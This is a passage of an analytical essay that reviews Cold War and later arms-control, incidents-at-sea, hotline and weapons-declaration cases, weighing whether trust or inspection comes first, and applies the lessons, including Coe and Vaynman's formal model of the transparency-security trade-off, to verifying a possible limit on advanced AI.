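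Kydd's model fits these events better than the claim that trust comes first. Inspectors at a military exercise see much less than inspectors in a missile factory, so the risk of accepting them was moderate. It was still large enough to provoke the Soviet military, which made the step hard to dismiss as a gesture. The Stockholm Document also shows that confidence-building can lead to inspection, because the negotiators had set out to reduce fears of surprise attack and did not need to agree on a cap on forces first. A single case cannot establish a general rule, however. The Helsinki measures had existed for more than ten years without producing any inspections, and the leadership in Moscow had changed in the meantime.

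### The INF Treaty

The INF Treaty abolished American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side's inspectors checked the destruction of the other's missiles, and some lived near the other's missile plant. In 1983 the two governments had disagreed so strongly that Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks.

Wheeler and colleagues argue that Gorbachev's growing trust in Reagan was a necessary but not sufficient condition of the INF Treaty. At Reykjavik the two leaders nearly agreed to abolish all nuclear weapons, but Reagan would not accept limits on his planned missile defences. Gorbachev nonetheless told his ambassador that he "could work with Reagan". In February 1987 he stopped insisting on limits to missile defence as a condition for a deal on medium-range missiles. In June the Soviets accepted inspections at missile factories and storage sites,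 and in July Gorbachev offered to give up all the missiles under negotiation, in Asia as well as Europe. Savranskaya and Blanton write in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that the Soviet military lost some of its most advanced weapons, especially the Oka missile.

Washington made no equivalent concessions, but according to Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser at the time, it avoided taking advantage. The administration would not try to overthrow the Soviet system, make arms talks depend on other disputes or gloat in public over Soviet concessions. Wheeler and colleagues think this restraint was enough to reassure Gorbachev that he could safely go further.

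There are at least two rival explanations. One is that the Soviet economy was too weak to keep up the competition. Wheeler and colleagues accept that this pressure mattered, but argue that it did not determine the policy, because Viktor Grishin and Grigory Romanov, Gorbachev's closest rivals for the leadership in 1985, would probably have continued the confrontation with the same economy. That is plausible but can't be tested. The other is that the Soviet Union risked little, because it would still have thousands of nuclear weapons after the treaty. In terms of the game, the possible loss was so small that Gorbachev needed little trust. Wheeler and colleagues reply that what counts is the risk leaders perceive, and many Soviet officers thought it was serious. But the decision was Gorbachev's, and Chernyaev believed that Gorbachev was motivated partly by a conviction that nobody would attack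 the Soviet Union.

The evidence of Gorbachev's trust is also weaker than it looks, because much of it comes from memoirs. In 1996 he described an April 1987 meeting with George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, as a milestone that had shown him Shultz truly wanted to cooperate. But at the time he complained to the Politburo that Shultz had offered nothing new and was "too closely connected to the military-industrial complex". He accepted factory inspections two months later. He may have trusted the Americans' intentions but doubted their ability to deliver, as Wheeler and colleagues suggest, since Reagan had lost control of the Senate and been weakened by the Iran-Contra scandal. He may also have remembered more trust than he had felt.

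In *Getting Your Message Across*, Bowen (2021) studied nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States and argues that American officials believed a signal when Soviet leaders had risked their own political position to send it. If so, the generals' anger at Gorbachev helped make his concessions convincing in Washington. On this account, personal warmth between leaders matters less than what each is seen to risk at home.

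The INF case partly supports both views of inspection. Gorbachev needed some confidence that Reagan would not exploit him before he would open Soviet factories. In Washington, inspection replaced trust, because Reagan needed it to satisfy people who trusted Moscow much less than he had come to. Wheeler and colleagues acknowledge that neither leader could have won over the sceptics in his own government without intrusive inspections. A future agreement on AI would face the same problem, because even if two presidents trusted each other, American senators and Chinese security officials might not share that trust.

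By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under INF Treaty inspection and had agreed to even more extensive inspections in START I, signed that year. This is consistent with inspection producing trust, but the Cold War was also ending, which would have made further agreements easier anyway. Past cooperation also did not bind later leaders. The INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and Russia later deployed a missile that the treaty banned. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, suggests that Moscow may have come to see the treaty as favouring the other side once the military balance had changed. The United States withdrew in 2019.

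### SALT II and the Moscow Treaty

Alecsandru tested the trust-first view on three treaties that limited long-range nuclear weapons. In the earliest, SALT II, signed in 1979, she found that Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev did little to convince each other of their good faith, and that their chief negotiators settled the hard questions, often in informal meetings. One question was how much each side could encrypt the data its missiles transmitted during test flights, which the other side wanted to intercept. The Soviet negotiators lacked much of the technical information they needed, so Alecsandru thinks they had to rely partly on their judgement of the Americans.

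Her explanation may be right for encryption, but SALT II is only a limited test of whether inspection needs trust, because it relied on national technical means without on-site inspection. The case suggests that rivals need little trust when checking reveals little that the other side couldn't already partly see for itself.

The Moscow Treaty of 2002 came from a much friendlier period. George W. Bush had planned to cut American warheads without a treaty, but Vladimir Putin wanted a binding one as a mark of Russia's standing. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Putin shared intelligence and accepted American bases in Central Asia. Alecsandru argues that this conduct earned him a limited, one-sided trust from Bush, who then agreed to a legal treaty because of it. The negotiators needed only about five meetings, and the three-page text contained no verification provisions.

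American senators presented the omission as a sign of progress. *Verification, GOP style* (2010), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, collects their statements from March 2003. Bill Frist, the Republican leader, said that "the trust between the United States and Russia" shone through. This fits the inverse view, in which friends need fewer inspectors. However, the two governments had not replaced inspection with trust, because START I, an older treaty, was still in force and its inspectors were still checking Russian missiles. Alecsandru claims only that trust influenced the legal form of the agreement, a much smaller result than letting in inspectors.

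Gallagher's warning that demands for verification can have other motives applies here. Paula DeSutter, the State Department official in charge of verification under Bush, said in 2007 that many of START I's detailed provisions were "no longer necessary". In 2010 she criticised President Obama's new treaty for weak verification. The Center supports arms control and chose these quotations to embarrass the treaty's opponents, so it may have left out better reasons for her change of mind, such as the worsening of relations with Russia since 2007.

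### New START

Alecsandru's best case for trust is New START, which Obama and the Russian president Dmitry Medvedev signed in April 2010. She traces the trust between them to secret talks about missile defence and Iran that began before the formal negotiations. In September 2009 Obama cancelled a planned missile defence system in Poland and the Czech Republic that Russia had opposed. American officials also showed the Russians spy photographs of a secret Iranian uranium plant, and Medvedev then publicly supported sanctions on Iran.

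The two presidents then settled several disputes over verification themselves. Russian negotiators had resisted an American request to put a serial number on every missile and bomber so that inspectors could track them. Medvedev accepted it on condition that the rule applied equally to both sides. Obama got the 18 inspections a year he wanted, though Moscow had proposed 10, and in return he accepted data from only five missile tests a year. The Americans lost their permanent monitors at the Russian missile factory in Votkinsk. According to an American official, the Russians kept asking why inspectors were necessary when "we're all friends now". They were arguing that trust reduced the need for inspection, while on Alecsandru's account trust between the presidents was making inspection easier to agree on.

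Other explanations account for much of this. Obama's defence secretary, Robert Gates, said the missile defence plan changed because Iran was developing shorter-range missiles faster than long-range ones, and the replacement system suited that threat better. The treaty needed less test data because, unlike START I, it did not limit how much weight a missile could carry. Alecsandru attributes the exchange of 18 inspections for less test data to trust, partly because she sees no rival explanation, but it also looks like ordinary bargaining, in which each side gives up what it values less.

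The last dispute over the treaty is some evidence against her argument. In February 2010 Medvedev again asked for binding limits on American missile defences, and Obama replied that on those terms "we're not going to have a treaty". Medvedev gave way some weeks later, either because he trusted Obama enough to proceed without the limits or because he believed the threat. Brad Roberts, a Pentagon official at the time, told Alecsandru that trust between the presidents was sufficient to conclude the treaty but "didn't permeate other layers of decision-making".

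Alecsandru calls her results mixed, and they are limited because all three negotiations she studied ended in a signed treaty. To show that trust was necessary, she would also need to find talks that failed because the leaders distrusted each other, and to rule out talks that succeeded despite distrust. The three treaties do show that personal relations can affect how much access negotiators accept once both governments want an agreement.

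### What a decade of inspections left behind

New START is the longest recent test of whether inspection builds trust. From 2011 the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year, and by 2018 both had completed the reductions the treaty required. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and a year later suspended its participation in the treaty's inspections and data exchange. The treaty expired in February 2026.

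Nine years of inspections did not create enough trust to survive the quarrel over Ukraine. They gave each government good evidence about the other's missiles, and so confidence in compliance, but they revealed little about what Russia intended to do in Europe. The record view therefore seems too optimistic, at least where inspection covers one kind of weapon and the distrust comes from something else.

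The inspections may still have been useful. Nobody knows how much worse relations would have been without them, or whether either side would have built more weapons in the 2010s if it had had to guess at the other's forces. Inspections first stopped for a medical reason, so that halt is not evidence about trust, and the two sides failed to resume them when relations were already collapsing. Lost trust was also not the only reason the treaty expired. It allowed a single extension of up to five years, which the two governments had used in 2021, so keeping its limits in legal force would have required a new agreement.

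The halt shows how inspection can fail when rivals most need it. In the invented game, a state without early warning stands to lose 20 instead of 5, and the belief in its rival's good faith that it needs before holding back rises from 0.5 to 0.8. At a belief of 0.6, an agreement would therefore be stable with inspectors present but not without them. Governments usually expel inspectors during a crisis, when the rival's belief in their good faith is already falling. Governments that rely on inspection to make up for weak trust therefore need to agree in advance what happens if inspections stop, such as how long a pause may last before the other side can stop complying.

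## What hotlines, conduct rules and data exchanges have achieved without inspection

The pandemic that stopped New START's inspections also forced the American and Russian navies to skip their 2020 annual meeting on dangerous encounters at sea, but naval leaders met again in Moscow in May 2021, according to Defense Mirror's *U.S., Russian Navies Discuss Air, Naval Interceptions* (2021). Officers' meetings are much easier to restart than visits to missile bases, but the naval talks had by then gone on for 48 years, with some gaps, and had never depended on inspectors. Other unverified measures have a far worse record. Chinese officials have refused calls on crisis lines, and the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons.

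### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

Horowitz and Scharre's CNAS paper takes the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea as its model for rules on autonomous vehicles. In the decade before the agreement, American and Soviet crews regularly harassed each other. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo 2012) describes ships bumping each other on purpose, low passes by aircraft and mock attacks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber making another close pass of the aircraft carrier USS Essex crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone on the bomber.

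Washington had proposed talks two months earlier, and Moscow accepted in November 1970, according to a summary by the American research group FAS. The naval staffs then needed only two sessions of nine days each. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to practical discussion between sailors, away from political attention. The US navy secretary, John Warner, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea agreement on 25 May 1972, during Nixon's summit in Moscow.

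The agreement requires ships to stay well clear of each other and use recognised signals when they manoeuvre within sight. They may not disrupt the other navy's formations or get in the way of ships launching aircraft. A ship shadowing another must keep far enough away not to endanger it. Captains may not stage mock attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights onto their bridges, and pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger shipping or aircraft. The two navies exchange information about incidents through their attachés and meet once a year to review the agreement. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on mock attacks to non-military ships.

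These rules leave a captain to judge what "well clear" means, so the agreement relied on commanders' self-control, as a paper from the Japanese institute JIIA points out. But when a captain breaks the rules, the other crew is always there to see and photograph it, so the navies could do without inspectors.

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. The figures come from an article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral, and depend heavily on what counts as an incident. A book by the historian David Winkler covers seven decades and lists only some 250 hostile encounters, according to Bogart's review, *Incidents at Sea*. A rate of 100 a year probably includes much milder encounters, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. The US navy secretary John Lehman also said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" in frequency from the 1960s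 and early 1970s.

Better relations could explain some of the fall, since the two governments signed the agreement at the height of détente. But in October 1973, when Israel was at war with Egypt and Syria, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides, and no serious incident occurred between them. Lehman made his remark in 1985, several years after détente collapsed.

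Satellites do not explain why encounters at sea became safer in the two years after 1972, because they had already been in use for more than a decade. They may have helped reduce clashes in the air. Hampton Roads Naval Museum's *What Prevented WWIII* (2018) reports that air clashes killed more than 100 American and Soviet airmen between 1945 and 1960, and that such incidents fell sharply once American reconnaissance satellites were working. New international rules for preventing collisions do not explain the change at sea either, because they came into force only in 1977.

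Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, doubts that the agreement deserves its reputation. The Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition* summarises his view that both governments wanted fewer incidents only in ways that suited their other strategic aims, and that the agreement changed the form of the confrontation without easing the tension. He is probably right about the tension, but the negotiators had set out to reduce collisions and never claimed the agreement would end the rivalry.

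### Why the navies kept meeting in bad years

*Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) describes the first review, held in Washington in May 1973. Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel had ordered his delegation to take no interest in secrets and to be completely honest with the Russians. When the Soviet delegation's luggage failed to arrive, Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev demanded to know where it was. Weinel replied, for reasons he never understood, that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev took this calmly and spent the rest of the visit praising Weinel as an honest man. The review went well and led to the protocol on non-military ships.

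The review meetings became much harder to hold after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. In April 1980 the United States sent the USS Harlan County to watch a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea, and accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules six times in eight days. Two more incidents followed that month. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, writes that the head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow on 12 May. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, objected that Moscow could treat a postponement as a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review existed to deal with such violations. The Americans went, but declined the usual lavish entertainment outside the capital, and their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

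Hospitality at the talks stayed sparse under Reagan. Soviet officers had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 they visited a home and garden centre in Virginia. Lehman still found the talks useful. He said in 1983 that when a new type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting and it stopped. The Americans also changed how their pilots approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. Each navy got something from the talks that it could not have got by protesting in public, which probably helped the agreement last.

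In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement's procedure. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, recalled telling the Soviets to "cut it out", and said that they did. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth found the Soviets anxious to restore confidence at the 1984 review. Both accounts are recollections by officers with a stake in the agreement, and Moscow had other reasons to avoid a second incident after the worldwide outrage over the first.

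The Soviet Navy also had a selfish reason to protect the arrangement. Captain Edward Melanson, a member of the American delegation, thought that dealing directly with the US Navy set the Soviet Navy apart from the other Soviet services. Pedrozo agrees that the arrangement brought prestige, and he considers this a reason not to offer China a similar deal. An Air University review of Winkler's book says navies can cooperate because of political tension as well as in spite of it, which makes sense if tension makes an accidental clash more frightening.

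The agreement helped much less when the governments disagreed about the law. Its rules covered only the high seas, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped American warships off Crimea, in waters that Moscow claimed as its own.

The reviews also lapsed after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The navies met in November 2013 and not again until 2015, according to Stars and Stripes' *Russian, American naval officials discuss safety at sea*. By then the United States was claiming that a Russian jet had flown within 10 feet of one of its reconnaissance aircraft. The navies met again in June 2016, according to U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA*, and in July 2018, according to the U.S. Navy. These meetings do not prove that pilots were following the rules, but Winkler described the close passes of 2016 as rare lapses in a 44-year-old agreement.

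### The American and Chinese navies

The United States and China signed a maritime agreement in January 1998 that set up regular consultations on safety but did not contain detailed rules like those in the 1972 U.S.-Soviet agreement. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane about 70 miles off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing at a Chinese airfield. China detained the 24 crew members for 11 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001). The two sides held a special meeting under the 1998 agreement that September.

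In March 2009, three Chinese government vessels and two cargo ships surrounded the USNS Impeccable, an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. The cargo ships tried to snag the cable the Impeccable was towing, then blocked its path, forcing it to make an emergency stop. In December 2013, a Chinese warship crossed the bow of the cruiser USS Cowpens at less than 500 yards, according to the Fox News opinion piece *Team Obama should take the Reagan approach to rising tensions*.

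The two governments tried again in 2014, when China accepted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a voluntary set of signals and safety rules for Pacific navies, and agreed with Washington on rules for encounters between their ships. In autumn 2018 a Chinese destroyer nearly collided with the USS Decatur (National Review, 2019). Two near-collisions, one before 2014 and one after, are too few to show a trend, but the second shows that the new rules did not end the most dangerous behaviour.

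Pedrozo, who worked on the 1998 agreement for the Pentagon, thinks that the 1972 rules would not have helped either. American and Soviet leaders both wanted their fleets to sail freely around the world, so they accepted each other's right to be present and disagreed only about how ships should behave when they met. Beijing regards American surveillance within its exclusive economic zone, which extends 200 nautical miles from its coast, as a threat to its security, while Washington considers it lawful. Chinese commanders therefore block surveillance ships deliberately, to make them leave, and a rule of conduct meant to prevent mistakes would not stop them. This argument also fits the collision off Crimea, where Moscow, like Beijing, objected to the presence of American ships.

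Pedrozo adds that most of the harassment between 2005 and 2009 came from ships of China's civilian maritime agencies, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not have covered. His other argument, that China's navy was too weak to deserve treatment as an equal, has become less convincing since 2012. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement* takes the opposite view on the main question, suggesting that a binding agreement could replace ambiguous, voluntary understandings and force both governments to face their different readings of the law of the sea. Such an agreement would be worthwhile only if they were willing to settle the legal dispute or set it aside as Washington and Moscow mostly did.

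The consultations have continued, with interruptions. The two militaries met in Shandong in November 2024 and assessed how both sides were applying the encounter code, according to Nghien cuu Bien Dong's *US-China Maritime Military Consultative Agreement (MMCA) 2024*, which notes that the arrangement is not legally binding and has at times been suspended. In 1980 American officials feared that postponing one review could endanger the whole agreement. Beijing has treated the meetings as something it can call off to show displeasure.

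### The Moscow hotline in June 1967

The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 carried its first substantive message on 5 June 1967, the day Israel went to war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan. By 10 June, President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, had exchanged 20 messages, according to the State Department. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) counts the 1967 war as the first of 11 known episodes in which either side used the line during the Cold War. The others include wars in 1971 and 1973. *Hotline Agreements* (Arms Control Association, 2020) notes that neither government has published an official list, so the full number is uncertain.

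Neither side used the hotline in the weeks before the war, when it might have done the most good. Moscow had helped to start the crisis on 12 May by giving Egypt false information about Israeli troops massing near Syria, and it turned down American proposals to calm the crisis. Kosygin's first message on 5 June called for an end to the fighting but offered no plan. It mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours. Simon and Simon infer that Soviet officials had drafted it before the war and hoped to gain time for their allies. The wording and timing fit this inference but do not prove it.

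The line was more useful on 6 June. Soviet newspapers had accused the United States of fighting on Israel's side, and Johnson told Kosygin to check, because "you know where our carriers are". Moscow asked its own ships in the Mediterranean, which found no sign of American planes in the fighting, and the Soviet press dropped the accusation. The message worked because Kosygin could check it without taking Johnson's word. But Kosygin did not tell Johnson what the ships had found, so American diplomats kept rebutting an accusation that Moscow no longer believed.

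On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty. Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin about the attack, so that Moscow would not misread American movements in the area, and Kosygin passed the explanation on to Egypt. The hotline's founders intended it for this kind of message. A message sent through the embassies might have arrived after the Soviet Navy had reached its own conclusions about the movements.

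Two days later, as Israel advanced into Syria, Kosygin used the line to warn Johnson that the Soviet Union would take the necessary steps, "including military", if the fighting did not stop. The leaders exchanged six messages in just over three hours. Johnson made no counter-threat and told Kosygin that Israel was about to stop, which it did that day. Simon and Simon give most of the credit to calm decisions in Washington. Israel had also achieved its aims by then, so the war might have ended that day without any messages.

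The hotline was also faster than other diplomatic channels. A KGB officer had orders to find out informally how the United States would respond if Soviet forces intervened, but by the time he met his American contact for lunch, the hotline exchange was largely over. If the exchange had gone badly, Kosygin would have had to decide what to do without that answer. Four days earlier, about ten hours had passed between the Soviet leadership deciding on a message and the message being sent. Simon and Simon conclude that a hotline is poorly suited to negotiating in a crisis, and their account suggests that it works best for sending a single fact the other side can check.

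### Calls that China did not take

The Washington–Moscow hotline at least carried messages in both directions. China and the United States opened a line between their leaders in 1998, but when a Chinese and an American military aircraft collided in April 2001, the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, could not get through to the Chinese foreign ministry. He recalled in The Wire China's *Eleven Days* that officials there "weren't accepting any phone calls from us at that time".

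A military line followed in 2008. One capital asks for a call and the other has 48 hours or more to respond, although officials can speak immediately. When Chinese vessels surrounded the American surveillance ship in March 2009, the US Navy tried to call. "No one answered. It just rang," Kristen Gunness, then a Pentagon adviser, recalled in Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). Officials spoke about 24 hours later. David Sedney, who negotiated the 2008 agreement, said Chinese staff would answer test calls and holiday greetings, but replied to anything sensitive by promising to check with their leaders.

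In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Within hours, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Wei declined, and China's defence ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere". A commentary from RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that a quick call could have prevented the crisis, and criticises Beijing for sharing information slowly at the start. A call earlier in the week might have helped, but by the time Austin rang, the balloon was down and the US secretary of state had cancelled a visit to Beijing.

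Part of the explanation for the silence is that Chinese leaders decide collectively and slowly, and do not let generals improvise. But the Soviet leadership also decided collectively in 1967, and it started most of the exchanges. A bigger difference is that Chinese leaders, according to Fortune, see a hotline as a way for Americans to talk themselves out of the consequences of a provocation. On that view, a reliable line would make it safer for Washington to fly and sail near China, so Beijing has little reason to provide one.

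Governments also close lines as a political signal. North Korea stopped answering South Korea's calls in February 2016, after the South closed a jointly run industrial park, and did not answer them again until January 2018. Russia and the United States suspended high-level military contact in autumn 2021, a few months before the invasion of Ukraine, and agreed to restore it only in February 2026, according to gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026).

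### Accidents and war between India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have a longstanding hotline between the officers who direct their military operations. In 2004 they agreed to add one between senior foreign ministry officials to help prevent a nuclear incident. According to the Arms Control Association, they had no direct link between their nuclear command authorities as of 2020.

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile, which landed in Pakistan near the town of Mian Channu and killed nobody. India publicly admitted the launch two days later, and Pakistan complained that it had not received an immediate warning. The two countries' 2005 agreement to warn each other of missile tests did not apply, because it covered planned tests of ballistic missiles. Luck and Pakistani restraint kept the accident from growing into a crisis. The case is evidence that having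 a hotline does not make officials use it, even when they have an innocent explanation and good reason to give it quickly.

The military hotline between India and Pakistan did better in May 2025. India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. On 10 May, after four days of missile, drone and artillery attacks, Pakistan's director of military operations called his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop firing that afternoon. Trump said that American mediation had ended the fighting, which India denied. Either way, the hotline did not prevent the conflict and probably did not cause the ceasefire. It let the two officers agree on the time and terms of a ceasefire that both governments had already decided to accept, and it stayed open when most other contact had broken down.

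The most durable South Asian measure is a data exchange between India and Pakistan. In December 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992. They continued through the Kargil war of 1999 and the military standoff that began in December 2001. They do not publish the lists, and neither country can check their accuracy by inspecting the other's sites.

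A government would gain little by leaving a plant off its list. It would avoid disclosing the plant's location, but would weaken its claim that the other side must not bomb it. Neither country has admitted to attacking a listed site, but this is weak evidence that the agreement works, because both have reason to hold back without it. A strike on a nuclear plant could spread fallout across the border and provoke a nuclear-armed enemy. The exchange probably matters most as a yearly sign that both governments still accept the rule against such attacks.

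### Biological declarations and chemical inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, which provided no inspectors, shows what can happen when a government has much more to gain by cheating. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons work under Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Washington suspected a violation but could not prove it, and Moscow kept to that explanation until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the weapons programme had existed.

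In 1986 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange yearly declarations, and in 1991 they extended the scheme. The declarations cover subjects such as high-security laboratories, defensive research, unusual disease outbreaks, vaccine factories and past weapons programmes. In most years since then, fewer than half the members have filed one, and dozens still do not. Many governments that file keep their declarations from the public. Nobody checks whether the forms are complete, and the Soviet Union took part in the first rounds while continuing its secret weapons programme. A false declaration can do more harm than a missing one because it gives other members a reason to stop looking for violations.

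Inspectors might have had trouble too. American and British experts visited several Soviet laboratories in January 1991 and came away more suspicious, but their hosts denied everything. Biological work needs little space and uses much of the same equipment as vaccine production.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows a comparison because it has inspectors. They have monitored the destruction of every stockpile that members declared, about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. No unverified declaration has produced a comparable result. Inspection does not account for all of this destruction, since in 1985, before the treaty existed, Congress had ordered most of the American stockpile destroyed. But it gave each government evidence that the others were destroying their stockpiles too.

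The Chemical Weapons Convention's failures lay outside the declared stockpiles. In September 2017 the treaty's inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed everything it had declared. Less than six months later somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury with a military nerve agent, and Britain held the Russian state responsible. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators from the treaty organisation later concluded that Syria's air force had used sarin again in March 2017. The treaty allows members to demand a surprise inspection anywhere on another member's territory, but none did in its first quarter-century. Governments may have feared a search that found nothing, or a similar demand in return.

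A fair comparison would credit inspectors with providing reliable information about declared weapons, but give them at most partial credit against hidden ones. Inspectors also made it easier to establish after an attack that somebody had broken the rule, because their organisation had laboratories and staff ready to collect samples. No standing body could do this in the Sverdlovsk case.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group in December 2022 to recommend ways to strengthen it and verify compliance before a review conference due by 2027. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. An AI system could search publications, trade records and satellite images for signs of illicit work, but could not detect a secret laboratory that left no such traces. As of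 April 2026 the convention still had no verification protocol.

### When unverified measures held

| Measure | Contact between the two sides | Could the other side see a breach? | Gain from a breach | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet naval rules of 1972 | Constant at sea, with a yearly review | Yes, at once | Small | Fewer incidents, and reviews through most crises |
| US–China naval rules of 1998 and 2014 | Constant at sea, with meetings that Beijing sometimes suspends | Yes, at once | Pressure on American ships to leave | Dangerous encounters continued |
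| India–Pakistan nuclear lists | Once a year, on paper | Seldom | Small | Exchanged every year since 1992 |
| Biological declarations | Once a year, on paper | Seldom | A secret weapon | Soviet programme continued |

Frequent contact helped the American and Soviet navies, because each review had recent cases to discuss and each side could soon see whether the other had changed its behaviour. It also gives officials practice, which the AI incident channel of 2026 has had little time to provide. But contact alone does not explain the difference between the first two rows, since American and Chinese ships also meet often. A shared fear of accidents does not explain it either, because China lost a pilot in 2001 and its vessels still took serious risks in 2009. A Chinese captain who drives off a surveillance ship achieves something his government wants, whereas a Soviet captain who bumped an American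 ship on the high seas achieved little for his.

Contact between military officers seems to have mattered most during political crises. Naval officers had a practical interest in keeping their crews alive, and the Soviet Navy gained standing from the yearly meetings. The Indian and Pakistani officers who arranged the halt in fighting in May 2025 could talk when their politicians would not. Austin's call in 2023, by contrast, had to go through a minister, who could not take it without making a political statement. But officers can keep a channel open only if their leaders let them, and the Pentagon nearly postponed the 1980 review.

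The nuclear lists suggest that having little to gain from cheating matters more than frequent contact. The two governments have exchanged them once a year for more than three decades, although they have fought each other several times in that period and cannot check what they receive. The biological declarations are similar paperwork, but the Soviet Union could gain a secret weapon by lying in them, and it lied. The ranking is uncertain because there are so few cases, and particularly because the 1972 agreement had nearly every advantage at once. None of the measures that held required a government to give up a capability it valued, so their success is weak evidence of whether a rival would honour an unchecked limit on advanced AI.

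## Whether AI can be inspected without exposing secrets

A limit on advanced AI would probably require inspectors to work inside a rival country's data centres. The main obstacle may be the transparency-security trade-off, since proof of compliance can also expose secrets.

### A model of the trade-off

Coe and Vaynman (2019) note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and that rivals could save much of that money by agreeing to stop competing. They find the usual explanation for why rivals rarely agree, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete because a state can end the secrecy by letting inspectors in. They use a model to examine why states so often don't.

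Two countries, A and B, divide something of value in each of an endless series of periods. B may try to arm, and A tries to find out whether it has. Each period follows the same order:

1. A either offers B a share or takes a costly action against it, such as war, sanctions or building more weapons of its own. The costly action ends the game.
2. B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leads to conflict.
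3. If B accepts, it chooses whether to invest in arms. Each attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*.
4. If B tried and failed, A detects the attempt with probability *τ*, which is higher if B is open. A never gets a false alarm.

Without a deal, B keeps trying to arm, and A either tolerates this or fights. If B succeeds, A sees the new weapons and has to offer B a larger share from then on. In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman point out that B stays closed to monitoring because openness would weaken it in a conflict, not because it wants to hide the arming, which A already takes for granted.

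In a deal, B agrees not to arm and A rewards it with better offers, which A withdraws if it catches B cheating. In slightly simplified notation, a deal without inspectors is possible if

δ[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ δ*λ*(*N* − *P*) − *k*

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. *N* is what B can expect from the rest of the game once it has armed, and *P* is what it can expect if the deal collapses, so *N* − *P* is the gain from arming successfully. B multiplies this gain by the chance of success, *λ*, and by δ, a number below 1 that makes future gains worth less than present ones, then subtracts the cost of trying, *k*.

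The left-hand side is what B risks. *S* is the value the two countries save by avoiding arming and conflict, and the most A can offer as a reward. B loses the reward if it succeeds in arming, which has probability *λ*, or if it fails and A detects the attempt, which has probability *τ*(1 − *λ*).

Inspectors raise *τ*, which makes cheating less attractive. But what they see may also help A in a conflict, so a deal with inspectors has to meet another condition:

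1 + δ*W* − *k* + δ[*λN* + (1 − *λ*)*P*] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

*W* is what A can expect from a conflict that it starts while B is open. The right-hand side is the total value the two countries have to share over the whole game. The left-hand side adds the value of the current period, which they have already divided (the 1), to what each could then get by abandoning the deal, A by attacking and B by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. If the left-hand side is larger, no division will keep both countries in the deal. Inspection can also change *S* and *P* in the earlier condition, because A may now prefer to punish B by attacking while it is open.

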